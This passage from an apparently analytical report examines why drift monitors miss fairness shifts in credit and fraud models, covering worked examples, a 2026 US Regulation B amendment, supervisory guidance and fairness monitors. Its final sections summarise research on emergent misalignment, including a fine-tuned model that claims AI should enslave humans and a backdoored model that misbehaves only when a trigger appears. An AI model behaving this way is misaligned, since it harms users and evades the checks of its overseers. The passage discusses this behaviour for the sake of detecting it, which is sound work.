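An operator who replaced the biased model with the correct one would see the measured error rate rise from zero to 2.5% and might well undo the change. If the operator calculated errors separately for each group, the biased model would look perfectly fair and the correct one would look biased against group B. The share of accounts flagged does differ, but the operator cannot tell from that alone whether group B really contains more abuse.

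Defaults are less open to this problem than human judgements, since a missed payment is a fact. But lenders influence who misses payments. Higher interest rates are associated with more defaults, and in slides presented in 2020, Fuster and colleagues estimated that this association in US mortgage data is about 1.7 times the causal effect, which would make more than half of it causal. A lender that overcharges one group will therefore cause some extra defaults in that group, and its next model will learn from them.

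A drift monitor will not detect unfairness that was present from the start, because it measures change relative to that starting point. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* makes this point about its own fraud controls. It also cites work by Bartlett and colleagues, who found that algorithmic mortgage lenders charged Latinx and Black borrowers more than others, although the gap was smaller than at traditional lenders. A drift monitor would not detect a gap like this if it stayed constant.

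A more accurate model can also widen a gap between groups when the labels are sound. *Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models for predicting mortgage defaults, using 9.4 million US loans from 2009 to 2013. Without using the borrower's race in either model, the study found an AUC of 0.857 for a logistic regression and 0.863 for a random forest. It then simulated a competitive market in which lenders use one model or the other to accept borrowers and set interest rates. The spread in the table is a group's average interest rate minus the market average, in percentage points.

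| Group | Accepted, logistic | Accepted, forest | Spread, logistic | Spread, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | 0.022 | 0.060 |

The random forest accepts more people from every group, and the gap in acceptance between Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers narrows from 12.6 to 11.8 percentage points. But the gap in interest rates widens from 0.105 to 0.150 points, an increase of more than 40%. A lender that monitored only acceptance would see a small improvement in fairness and miss the growing gap in interest rates.

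The forest does this mainly because, as a more flexible model, it spreads its predictions out around the same average. Suppose the old model gives everyone in a bracket a 5% probability of default, and the new one correctly splits them into equal halves at 2% and 8%. If 70% of group A is in the safer half and 70% of group B is in the riskier half, group A's average prediction falls to 3.8% and group B's rises to 6.2%. Guessing people's race is not the main cause, since adding race to the logistic regression produced less than 8% of the improvement in accuracy that came from switching to the forest.

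One can reasonably deny that this is unfair, because each prediction is more accurate than before. It would be acceptable under a rule that requires only accurate pricing, but might not be under one that limits price gaps. Either way, a performance monitor would only record better performance. The score distribution changes, so PSI might rise, but a lender that replaces its model normally takes a new reference sample from the new model's development data, which resets the comparison.

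### An alarm with the wrong information

Ethical shifts often come with other changes, so an ordinary monitor may still raise an alarm. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) followed a credit model over several years that included a simulated recession. The racial gap in approval rates varied between about one and three percentage points, and the gap among creditworthy applicants varied between about one and eight. The changes were largest in the recession, when variables about employment gained influence. The paper treats this as confirmation that input drift directly affects fairness. A correlation over a few years can't establish that, but the connection is plausible.

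The alarm carries no information about fairness. In the toy scorecard, the share of applicants with short histories rose from 50% to 80%, for a PSI of 0.42. Suppose the lender declines everyone with a short history. If the share is 80% in each of two equally large groups, the false-decline rate is 79% in both. If the share is 70% in one group and 90% in the other, the rates are about 69% and 89%. The PSI is 0.42 in both cases, and it would also be 0.42 if the new applicants came from a group that the lender had long neglected and was now trying to reach.

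An operator who gets such an alert will look for a loss of accuracy and perhaps retrain the model. This may not change the gap, and retraining can also create one, as in the two-group example.

*Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) warns that drift may be harder to detect when it occurs mainly or first in small protected groups. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia and de Alfaro, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts people's income bracket from census data. At first, the model is almost always right about women under 36 in the private sector, who make up about 10% of the population. When their pay rises as the gender pay gap shrinks, the model becomes much less accurate for them, but its overall accuracy barely moves. If accuracy in a group of this size fell by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy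 would fall by only two. A lender that relied on the outdated model would underestimate these women's incomes.

### Feeding the detectors something else

A defender of drift detection could reply that the problem lies in what operators have the detectors count, not in the detectors themselves. An operator can have DDM count errors only among frauds, and a lender could likewise have it count false declines only in group B.

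Giobergia and de Alfaro's method, DriftInspector, does essentially this. It lists every combination of recorded attributes, such as age and gender, that covers more than a chosen share of the training data. For each of these subgroups it compares a rate h, which can be accuracy or the false positive rate, between a reference window R and the current window C:

$$t = \frac{|\mu_R - \mu_C|}{\sqrt{\nu_R + \nu_C}}$$

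Here μ is the estimated rate in a window and ν is the variance of that estimate. In the two-group example, t is zero for the overall error rate. The false-decline rate in group B rises from 10% to 17.5% among 4,000 people, which gives a t of about 9.8, far more than chance would plausibly produce. The arithmetic is the same as for an ordinary performance monitor, but the operator needs to know each applicant's group and, for false declines, outcomes that lenders do not normally have.

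Other papers have adapted detectors in a similar way. *FairCanary* (2021) tracks whether a model's predictions for two groups move apart. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies a cumulative-sum test, related to Page-Hinkley, to a gap between groups in simulated data.

Some statistics can respond to an ethical change without group labels. The fraud simulation in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* includes one that measures the model's confidence in its wrong decisions. A missed fraud costs ten times as much as a false decline, so the model declines a payment when its fraud probability exceeds 9.1%. For each mistake, the method divides the cost of the mistake by the difference between the predicted and the actual cost of declining. A genuine payment declined at a predicted probability of 10% gets a ratio of 0.91, and one declined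 at 20% gets 0.45. After the retraining, the model declined many customers in the affected segment with more confidence. The ratio for all mistakes combined fell from 0.769 to 0.745 and set off an alarm after 13 batches. Anyone monitoring the model needed to look at segments only after the alarm, to find out who was affected.

This is a good result for a statistic that pools everyone, but the method needs true labels, so in practice it would run weeks behind. In repeated simulations, the average delay was 18 batches, and the method caught 83% of changes when the retrained model relied less on the segment. A more fundamental limit is that it uses only scores and outcomes, so the ratio would not change if two groups exchanged scores, as in the lending example.

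### How far the claim holds

The claim that drift monitors miss ethical shifts is largely true of the monitors that banks and security teams usually run, because these pool everyone and measure only inputs, scores or total errors. An ethical shift may raise an alarm if it disturbs one of those quantities, but the alarm will not show the operator that anyone has been treated unfairly. The methods themselves could capture some ethical shifts but not others, depending on what the operator can supply.

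| What is wrong | What an operator needs to detect it |
|---|---|
| Errors have moved between groups | Each person's group, and outcomes for declined as well as approved cases |
| The decisions rest on forbidden grounds | Access to the model |
| The labels record unfair decisions | Labels from an independent source |
| The standard has changed | The new rule, and someone to compare the decisions with it |

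A drift detector can use what the first row lists without any change to its mathematics, but the research literature tends to treat drift detection and fairness separately. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, for example, explicitly excluded fairness monitoring from its literature search. Better data would not help with the last row, because the decisions, the people and the outcomes can all stay the same on the day the rule changes.

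## When the legal or social standard changes and the data do not

On 21 July 2026, the United States changed the standard for judging lending models, while the models and their applicants stayed the same. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had published an amendment on 22 April that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a policy that harmed a protected group even if nobody intended the harm. The law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), gives the effective date and notes that the CFPB had never before taken the position that ECOA excludes this kind of liability.

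### One model on two days in July

ECOA bans discrimination in any part of a credit transaction on grounds such as race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the official text of the amendment, discusses claims of disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment occurs when a lender treats people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. Under the old commentary to Regulation B, such a policy could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with less disparate impact.

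Under the new text, ECOA does not provide for the effects test. A neutral criterion now violates the rule only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

Suppose the lender in the earlier two-group example makes car loans, and the groups are men and women. After retraining, its model approves 82% of men and 70% of women, although 80% of each group would repay. Nobody at the lender intended the gap. On 20 July, a woman the lender had declined could have relied on the effects test. The lender would have struggled to show a business need, because its previous model made just as many errors and approved 76% of each group. On 21 July, without evidence of intent, the same gap no longer breaks Regulation B.

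| | 20 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PSI of the scores | 0 | 0 |
| Error rate | 12% | 12% |
| Approval rates, men and women | 82% and 70% | 82% and 70% |
| Unintended gap in car loans | Open to challenge under Regulation B | Outside Regulation B |
| Unintended gap in home loans | Open to challenge under the Fair Housing Act | Open to challenge under the Fair Housing Act |
| A bank's loan program for women only | Allowed under certain conditions | Not allowed |

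No monitor can detect this change, even one that tracks the approval gap between men and women. The lender would have to read the amendment to learn that the gap's legal meaning had changed.

The last row of the table concerns special purpose credit programs, which serve people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. A for-profit lender could previously limit such a program to people who shared a characteristic such as sex. The amendment bans these lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. It loosened one standard and tightened another on the same day, so a lender could not adjust to both changes by moving one alarm limit.

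### The argument over the effects test

The CFPB relies mainly on the wording of ECOA. In a 2015 case about the Fair Housing Act, the Supreme Court held that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as people's mindset, and if this reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which describes a consequence. ECOA bans only discrimination "on the basis of" the listed characteristics. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original Regulation B, had justified the effects test by legislative history alone, which the CFPB considers insufficient.

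The agency also worries that lenders trying to avoid liability may take race or sex into account when they design their policies, which could conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Another concern for the agency is that these lenders may avoid new methods that would give more people access to credit.

Opponents of the CFPB's reading of "on the basis of" note that the Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and that Congress passed ECOA soon afterward. A 1976 Senate report cited *Griggs* as a guide and left courts free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. ECOA also bases punitive damages partly on how intentional a violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that intention comes in degrees. Opponents add that the Supreme Court found disparate-impact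 liability in a section of the Fair Housing Act that does not mention effects. The CFPB answers that other parts of that act indicate that effects count, and that ECOA has no similar provisions.

Lower courts have mostly favoured the opponents, though without much analysis. Two federal appeals courts found that ECOA covers disparate impact, but the Supreme Court vacated one of these decisions on other grounds. Two others assumed that it does without deciding the question. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, describes the record more strongly, as 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. It traces the change to a 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability across the government.

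The practical dispute matters more for machine learning. Many commenters on the proposal told the CFPB that intent is hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. In the car loan example, the gap came from retraining, so a plaintiff would find no one who intended it. The CFPB answers that deliberate proxies remain illegal and that the effects test could burden AI developers and so limit access to credit. If some harmful policies now escape liability under ECOA, the CFPB regards that as Congress's choice. The opponents have the stronger practical argument, since a ban on deliberate proxies does little about a disparity that a model learned by itself, but this does not settle what Congress meant in the 1970s.

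Two non-profit organisations and two companies sued the CFPB in a federal court in Washington on 27 May. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to law, beyond the agency's powers, and invalid because of how the government appointed the agency's acting director. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) identifies the companies as BLDS, which sells statistical analysis to banks and others, and the software developer SolasAI. Both companies know the subject well and have a commercial interest in it, since a lender without disparate-impact liability has less reason to buy fair-lending analysis.

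"The statute did not change," Lisa Rice, president of the National Fair Housing Alliance, said in WRE News' *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB*. The CFPB also holds that ECOA has had one meaning since Congress enacted it, but the two sides disagree about what that meaning is. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). If a court struck down the amendment, the effects test would return to Regulation B. ECOA protects lenders that followed an official rule in good faith before a court rejected it, so a lender should record which version of the rule applied on the date of each decision.

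### What still applies to lenders

Disparate treatment remains illegal under ECOA, and the Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in home loans. Some state laws also cover disparate impact. The same approval gap may therefore be open to challenge in a bank's mortgages but not in its car loans, or in one state but not in its neighbour. For this reason, one anonymous commenter on the proposal expected hardly any change in how banks organise their fair-lending checks.

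Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating their applicants' demographics to check their own policies. The CFPB declined because it thought the necessary guidance was too detailed for a regulation and because it had no authority over the other laws involved. Lenders still have good reasons to measure gaps between demographic groups.

### What US supervisors ask banks to monitor

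Regulation B recommends a form of drift monitoring. A lender may use age to predict default only if its scoring system is statistically sound, and it has to revalidate the system periodically. The commentary suggests doing this by calculating the delinquency rate in each score band or by analysing "population stability over time", which is what PSI measures. In the amendment, the CFPB kept both suggestions but deleted a warning, two paragraphs further on, that neutral factors in a scoring system could fail the effects test.

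The agencies that supervise banks give more general advice. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on models, SR 11-7. The new version, SR 26-2, attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" associated with models. SR 11-7 referred to adverse consequences in general and listed damage to a bank's reputation alongside financial loss.

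On its natural reading, the narrower definition counts the harm to a woman whom the car lender wrongly declines as model risk only if it also costs the lender money, for example because the lender loses a good customer or has to defend a lawsuit. When the CFPB removed the effects test, a lawsuit became less likely to succeed, so the lender's model risk under this definition fell even though its model kept declining the same women.

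Under SR 26-2, ongoing monitoring evaluates whether a model is "performing as expected" when products, exposures, activities, clients, data or market conditions change. The agencies also recommend comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, such as by back-testing. If the model no longer performs as expected, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it. PSI and the error-rate detectors are well suited to this kind of monitoring. The guidance does not list changes in the law among the conditions to watch, although a bank could include legal compliance in what it expects of a model.

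SR 26-2 is also not enforceable. The agencies will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. SR 26-2 excludes deterministic rule-based software, so it would not cover a fixed rule that blocks every card payment from a certain country, even if that rule affected one group of customers far more than others.

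The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanies the new guidance, rescinds 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, including an appendix on safety and compliance issues. It also announces a request for information about banks' use of AI.

### A separate framework for generative AI

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which can take actions such as starting a payment, because the agencies considered both too new and too quick to change. On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54 to help its examiners assess them. The bulletin uses the term "Super Intelligence", which the federal government has adopted for AI in general and which does not imply that a system is more intelligent than people.

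The framework ties the strength of controls to the harm a system could cause. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four tiers. In the lowest-risk tier, people control the system and it exposes no customer or financial data. In the highest, the system has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) predicts that examiners will look more closely at payment agents, real-time credit decisions and systems that release fraud holds. Examiners may also consider whether the bank can reverse a decision. A simple agent that can move a customer's money may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

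Parts of the OCC framework come closer to ethical content than SR 26-2 does, because they treat harm to customers separately from financial loss. Under the framework, a single validation also may not be enough. As Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains, the same system can give different outputs to the same input, and its behaviour can change after an update, a new prompt or a modification by a supplier. A bank may therefore need to test again even if its customers have not changed.

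National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists the framework's six areas for examiners, which range from the actions a system may perform to the evidence that its controls still work. The framework also has 16 more detailed topics, including compliance and data governance. It imposes no new duties on banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves by it. Traditional credit scorecards stay under SR 26-2, so an examiner may pay more attention to customer harm from an agent that releases a few hundred held payments than to harm from a scorecard that decides a million loans.

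### The European Union's monitoring duty

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and use them to evaluate whether it still meets the act's requirements. These include examining training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. EU law on access to goods and services still prohibits indirect discrimination by sex or ethnic origin, the European counterpart of disparate impact. If the car lender also used its model in Germany, it could face a claim there that it no longer faced under Regulation B.

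If a court adopted a stricter interpretation of indirect discrimination, a provider that must evaluate continuing compliance would have reason to check its existing figures against the new interpretation. A bank that follows SR 26-2, however, could conclude that its model still performs as expected.

The act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. That exception covers the card issuer's fraud model discussed earlier, whose wrong declines moved from one customer group to another. Article 72 would therefore not require its provider to look for the change, though anti-discrimination laws may still apply.

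The high-risk duties are also not yet in force for credit scoring. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A scorecard already in service by then comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly. This gives a bank a reason to leave an old scorecard unchanged, even when a newer one would be fairer.

### Values that change without an effective date

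Anyone who reads legal notices can easily spot a change in the law. The CFPB proposed its amendment in November 2025, about eight months before it took effect. Social values change without such notice. Congress banned credit discrimination by sex and marital status in 1974, and added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds in 1976. Many people had surely objected to such discrimination before Congress banned it. A scorecard that deducted points from divorced applicants might have predicted defaults equally well throughout the 1970s, so its error rate would not have shown that people were coming to find it unacceptable.

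In *Diachronic Interpretability and Machine Learning Systems* (2022), Sylvie Delacroix, a philosopher of law and ethics, makes two arguments about the passage of time. The first is that what a system has learned may become useless when society changes and different people arrive. This is ordinary drift, and the monitors in the earlier sections can detect some of it.

Delacroix's second argument concerns practices with ethical or legal significance. People in these practices keep disputing what their values require, and the practices can't improve unless they do. A trained system keeps the values in its training examples until someone changes it. If staff come to treat its outputs as settled, they have fewer occasions to ask whether there is a better way, and may gradually lose the ability to ask. She therefore wants people to be able to contest a system's outputs in five years as well as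 today, which an explanation that satisfies users now does not ensure.

A loan officer who had to count divorce against applicants case by case might eventually have felt uneasy about the policy and challenged it. With a scorecard, the deduction for divorce is one number among many, and the officer sees only the total. The scorecard removes a source of moral pressure on the lender without causing any drift.

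One reply is that a model should stay fixed until an institution with the authority to change its standard does so openly. A scorecard that adjusted itself to changing values would need a way to measure them, and choosing that measure would be political. The dispute over Regulation B shows the difficulty. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed. A system that learned from the comments would have kept the effects test, while one that followed the regulation would have dropped it. Neither result would show what the public as a whole believed, because people who write to a regulator are not a random sample. But an agency at least has to publish its reasons, and opponents can take it to court.

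This reply is convincing about who should decide, and a fixed model also lets applicants, auditors and courts know which rules it applies. But the reply assumes that reviews take place and that reviewers ask the right questions. If a bank reviews a scorecard only after an alert, and its alerts respond only to inputs and errors, the deduction for divorce could remain for decades. The bank also needs scheduled reviews, even when there are no alerts, and some of the reviewers should be outsiders. Staff who have used a scorecard for ten years may no longer notice assumptions that are obvious to an applicant who has just lost points for being divorced.

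## Monitors that measure fairness or values directly

An operator can also monitor an ethical quantity directly. For fairness, this is usually a disparity between groups, such as the difference in their false-decline rates. The operator computes it every week or month and applies a sequential test to it, much as ADWIN and related detectors do with error rates. For a system that writes text, the operator first has to turn the values expressed in its outputs into a number, which is much harder.

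### A gap between groups, month by month

*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) argues for such monitors because analysts have usually found discrimination by deployed systems only years later. A monitor that runs alongside the system can raise an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Let p be a group's false-decline rate in one month and n the number of its applicants who would repay. The gap between groups A and B and its standard error are

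$$d = p_B - p_A, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

The earlier two-group example had 4,000 creditworthy applicants in each group, so the standard error before the retraining was about 0.7 percentage points. The jump to a 15-point gap would be unmistakable. Many real groups are much smaller, and the table shows how far a group's measured rate can stray by chance from a true rate of 10%.

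| Creditworthy applicants in the group | Standard error | Range of the measured rate in 95% of months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 1.7% to 18.3% |
| 160 | 2.4 points | 5.4% to 14.6% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 7.4% to 12.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 8.1% to 11.9% |
| 4,000 | 0.5 points | 9.1% to 10.9% |

That lender's rule allowed a gap of five percentage points. The lender needs about 690 creditworthy applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 15% in a single test at the 5% significance level.

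A sequential test can make up for small numbers by adding up evidence over several months. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) works much like the Page-Hinkley test, but measures each month's excess over the normal gap d₀ in standard errors:

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + \frac{d_t - d_0}{s} - \tfrac12\right), \qquad \text{alarm if } C_t > 4$$

Suppose the smaller group has 160 creditworthy applicants a month and the other group is so large that its rate has almost no sampling error. With these settings, the test raises a false alarm about once in 340 months. It detects a five-point increase in the gap in about three months and a 2.5-point increase in about eight.

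*KAISEN* (2026) applies a CUSUM test to differences between patient groups in the error of models that predict clinical risk. It reports the average time to a false alarm and the detection delay, which an operator needs before choosing a limit. It calls this an initial probe, well short of a validated monitoring tool, and notes that little other work has used such tests for fairness in clinical AI.

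Most fairness tests would work badly as monitors. According to *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), they typically use a fixed dataset and test whether two groups' rates are exactly equal. They therefore share the problems with repeated testing and large samples described earlier. The paper proposes a sequential test that allows some difference between the rates.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that update their estimate of a system's bias after every decision and give a margin of error. In one version, the margin is valid at any single moment the operator chooses in advance. A second version gives a wider margin that is valid at all moments together, which suits an operator who checks the estimate every day.

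*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) argues that a large early disparity between groups can be a problem in itself, and not merely weak evidence of a future one, even when the margin of error is wide. In its example, an employer has seen three candidates from each of two groups and hired one from the first and two from the second. The hiring rates differ by a third, but six decisions reveal almost nothing about the employer's long-run behaviour. The argument is reasonable for a rule about how people are treated, because those turned down may care more about what has already happened than about whether the model tends to disadvantage their group, which is what a statistical test measures.

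### Groups, outcomes and a million bank accounts

The lender also has to know who belongs to which group. If it guesses, for example from surnames and addresses, its mistakes shrink the measured gap. Suppose the guesses are right for 80% of people in each group of the two-group example, and wrong guesses are unrelated to the lender's decisions. After the retraining, the people guessed to be in group A have a false-decline rate of 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 17.5%, or 5.5%, and those guessed to be in group B have a rate of 14.5%. The lender would measure a gap of 9 percentage points instead of 15.

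Fairness monitors also need data on outcomes, because a gap in approval rates may reflect a real difference in risk. Lenders normally lack this data for the people they turned down.

Dividing applicants into finer groups makes each group's measured rate noisier and increases the number of tests. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands give 40 combinations. With 10,000 creditworthy applicants a month, the average combination has 250, and its measured false-decline rate has a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points either way. Forty tests at the 5% significance level would also produce two false alarms a month on average.

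Public data for testing such monitors are scarce. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) published the Bank Account Fraud datasets with the paper *Turning the Tables* so that researchers could study bias and change over time together. Each of the six datasets has a million synthetic applications to open a bank account, modelled on real records. About 1% are fraudulent, and each record includes the applicant's age and the month of the application. Two of the datasets have a deliberately added difference between customer groups that exists in the training months but not afterwards. A model trained on the early months is then applied to applications in which the relation between group and fraud has changed, and a fairness monitor should detect this kind of change.

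The data covers eight months and averages 125,000 applications a month. If a group makes up a tenth of applicants and the model wrongly flags 5% of its honest members, the monthly rate of wrongful flags has a margin of error of about 0.4 points. But the group has only about 140 frauds a month, so if the model catches half of them, the monthly catch rate has a margin of about eight points. The monitor would quickly detect a rise in wrongful flags but could take months to detect a fall in the share of frauds caught. The datasets are less suitable for studying slow changes, because researchers usually train on the first six months and have only two left for monitoring.

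### Detecting the shift without group labels

The monitor described earlier from *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* detected a shift in false declines between customer segments without using segment labels. It relies on a mathematical result that regret, the extra cost of acting on a prediction instead of the truth, equals the covariance between costs and decisions, accumulated as uncertainty grows from zero to its actual level. For a model that only approves or declines payments, the calculation reduces to the ratio given earlier, which is high when mistakes are borderline cases and low when the model is confidently wrong.

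Total regret rose by only 3% in the simulation and never triggered an alarm, because retraining moved false declines between segments but added few new ones. The cost of missed frauds also makes up most of total regret, so the change in false declines had little effect on it.

The table shows the monitor's performance at different alarm limits, measured in standard deviations below the ratio's normal level. In the weaker change, the retrained model relied less on the segment. Each result comes from 30 simulations with windows of 20 batches, and the average delay includes only detected changes.

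| Alarm limit | False-alarm rate | Original change detected | Average delay, original change | Weaker change detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4% | 100% | 18 batches | 83% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 35 batches | 43% |
| 5 | 0% | 80% | 83 batches | 13% |

Even at the lowest limit, the weaker change took 65 batches to detect on average. A longer window of 30 batches raised its detection rate from 83% to 93% but slightly increased false alarms.

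An operator who knew which segment to watch could do much better. Each batch has about 290 genuine payments from the affected segment, so the segment's normal false-decline rate of 11% has a standard error of 1.9 points. The rise to 25% is more than seven standard errors, so it would almost certainly be visible in the first batch after the retraining.

The ratio is most useful when nobody knows in advance which customers will be affected. The ratio fell from 0.77 to 0.58 within the disadvantaged segment and rose to 0.87 elsewhere. All of these tests used synthetic data with a single abrupt change, so they do not show how the monitor would handle a gradual one. The monitor also depends on the costs the bank assigns, so if the bank sets the cost of a false decline too low, the monitor will give false declines too little weight.

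### Fair components and an unfair total

A bank may use many automated components to decide on credit, and their combined result can be unfair even if each one passes its own fairness check. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, who work at the Spanish bank Santander, simulated 200 such components and two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. One group had thin credit files, so the estimates of its creditworthiness were more uncertain (0.65 on the simulation's scale, compared with 0.30 for the other group).

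A cautious component multiplies its aversion to uncertainty by the uncertainty of the estimate and subtracts the result from the applicant's score. With an aversion of 0.3, the deduction is 0.09 for a normal file and 0.195 for a thin one. With an aversion of 1, the deductions are 0.30 and 0.65. A check that only tests whether applicants with the same final score get the same decision will pass in both cases.

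In the simulation, a shared signal about loan losses made all the components more cautious. The gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no component violated its own checks. A control that monitored the overall gap and restricted some components whenever the gap exceeded 5 points held it at 5.2 points. This control used exact, immediate measurements of the gap, which a real bank would not have.

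A second simulation tested whether a monitor can give a warning before any rule is broken. At each step, the system took 400 decisions of eight types, one of which was forbidden. The monitor compared the observed mix of decisions with the expected one:

$$M_2 = 1 - \frac{D_{JS}(P_{\text{observed}}\,\|\,P_{\text{expected}})}{\ln 2}$$

D_JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. M₂ is 1 if the distributions match and 0 if they do not overlap. A competing monitor counted forbidden decisions. Both were set to a false alarm rate of at most 5%. M₂ raised an alarm a median of 65 steps before forbidden decisions reached the unacceptable level of 10%, compared with 12 steps for the count.

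The size of this lead is mostly due to the design. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues made the system reshuffle its permitted decisions for 70 steps before the forbidden ones began to increase, and only M₂ could respond to the reshuffling. If the forbidden decisions had increased from the start, there would have been no early signs to detect. They acknowledge this and claim only that such a monitor can help when the mix of decisions changes before the harm appears. PSI might have given a similar warning, and they list it among the simpler methods that M₂ must still be shown to outperform.

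M₂ also covers only the categories that someone has chosen. If the categories are "approve" and "decline", M₂ would stay at 1 in the two-group example, because the overall approval rate never changed.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

A lender can eventually compare a prediction with whether the borrower repaid, but many answers from a language model have no single correct label. The model's answers can also get worse on subjects the operator never thought to check.

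Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

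*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with other training data, including risky financial advice. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

A bank that adapts a language model to answer questions about accounts would probably monitor its answers about accounts. To catch a change like this one, it would also have to ask the model a fixed set of unrelated questions after every update. If 20% of the answers to these questions are misaligned, there is a 99% chance that 20 independent answers will include at least one misaligned answer. If only 1% are misaligned, the bank needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance of getting at least one.

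A fixed set of questions can still miss the problem. Betley and colleagues also trained a model that gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so anyone who tested it without the trigger would have found it normal. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found internal activity patterns associated with the effect. An operator with access to the model could monitor these patterns as well as its answers, which may help detect what the questions miss.

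### Three measures of value drift

Three papers each propose a number that an operator could track to detect value drift, a change over time in the values that a model's outputs express. *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025) calls its number ethical entropy. *The Moral Consistency Pipeline* (Jamshidi, Wazed Nafi and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's answers to ethical questions that the pipeline generates. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a goal drift index for models that repeatedly revise their own work.

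| Measure | What it computes | Models tested | Who or what judges the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical entropy | How widely answers spread over five kinds of behaviour | Versions of Llama 3, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini | A small language model trained on human labels |
| Moral Consistency Pipeline | A weighted average of scores for language, safety and reasoning | GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek | Automatic scoring, without human labels |
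| Goal drift index | The distance between a new answer and the model's first one | Qwen3-8B | Automatic distance measures, with weights and limits based on human labels |

To compute ethical entropy, Fadli collects 100 answers to the same prompt. A classifier sorts them into five categories: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, justified refusal, unjustified refusal, and off-topic. If p is the share of answers in each category, the entropy is

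$$S = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \ln p_i$$

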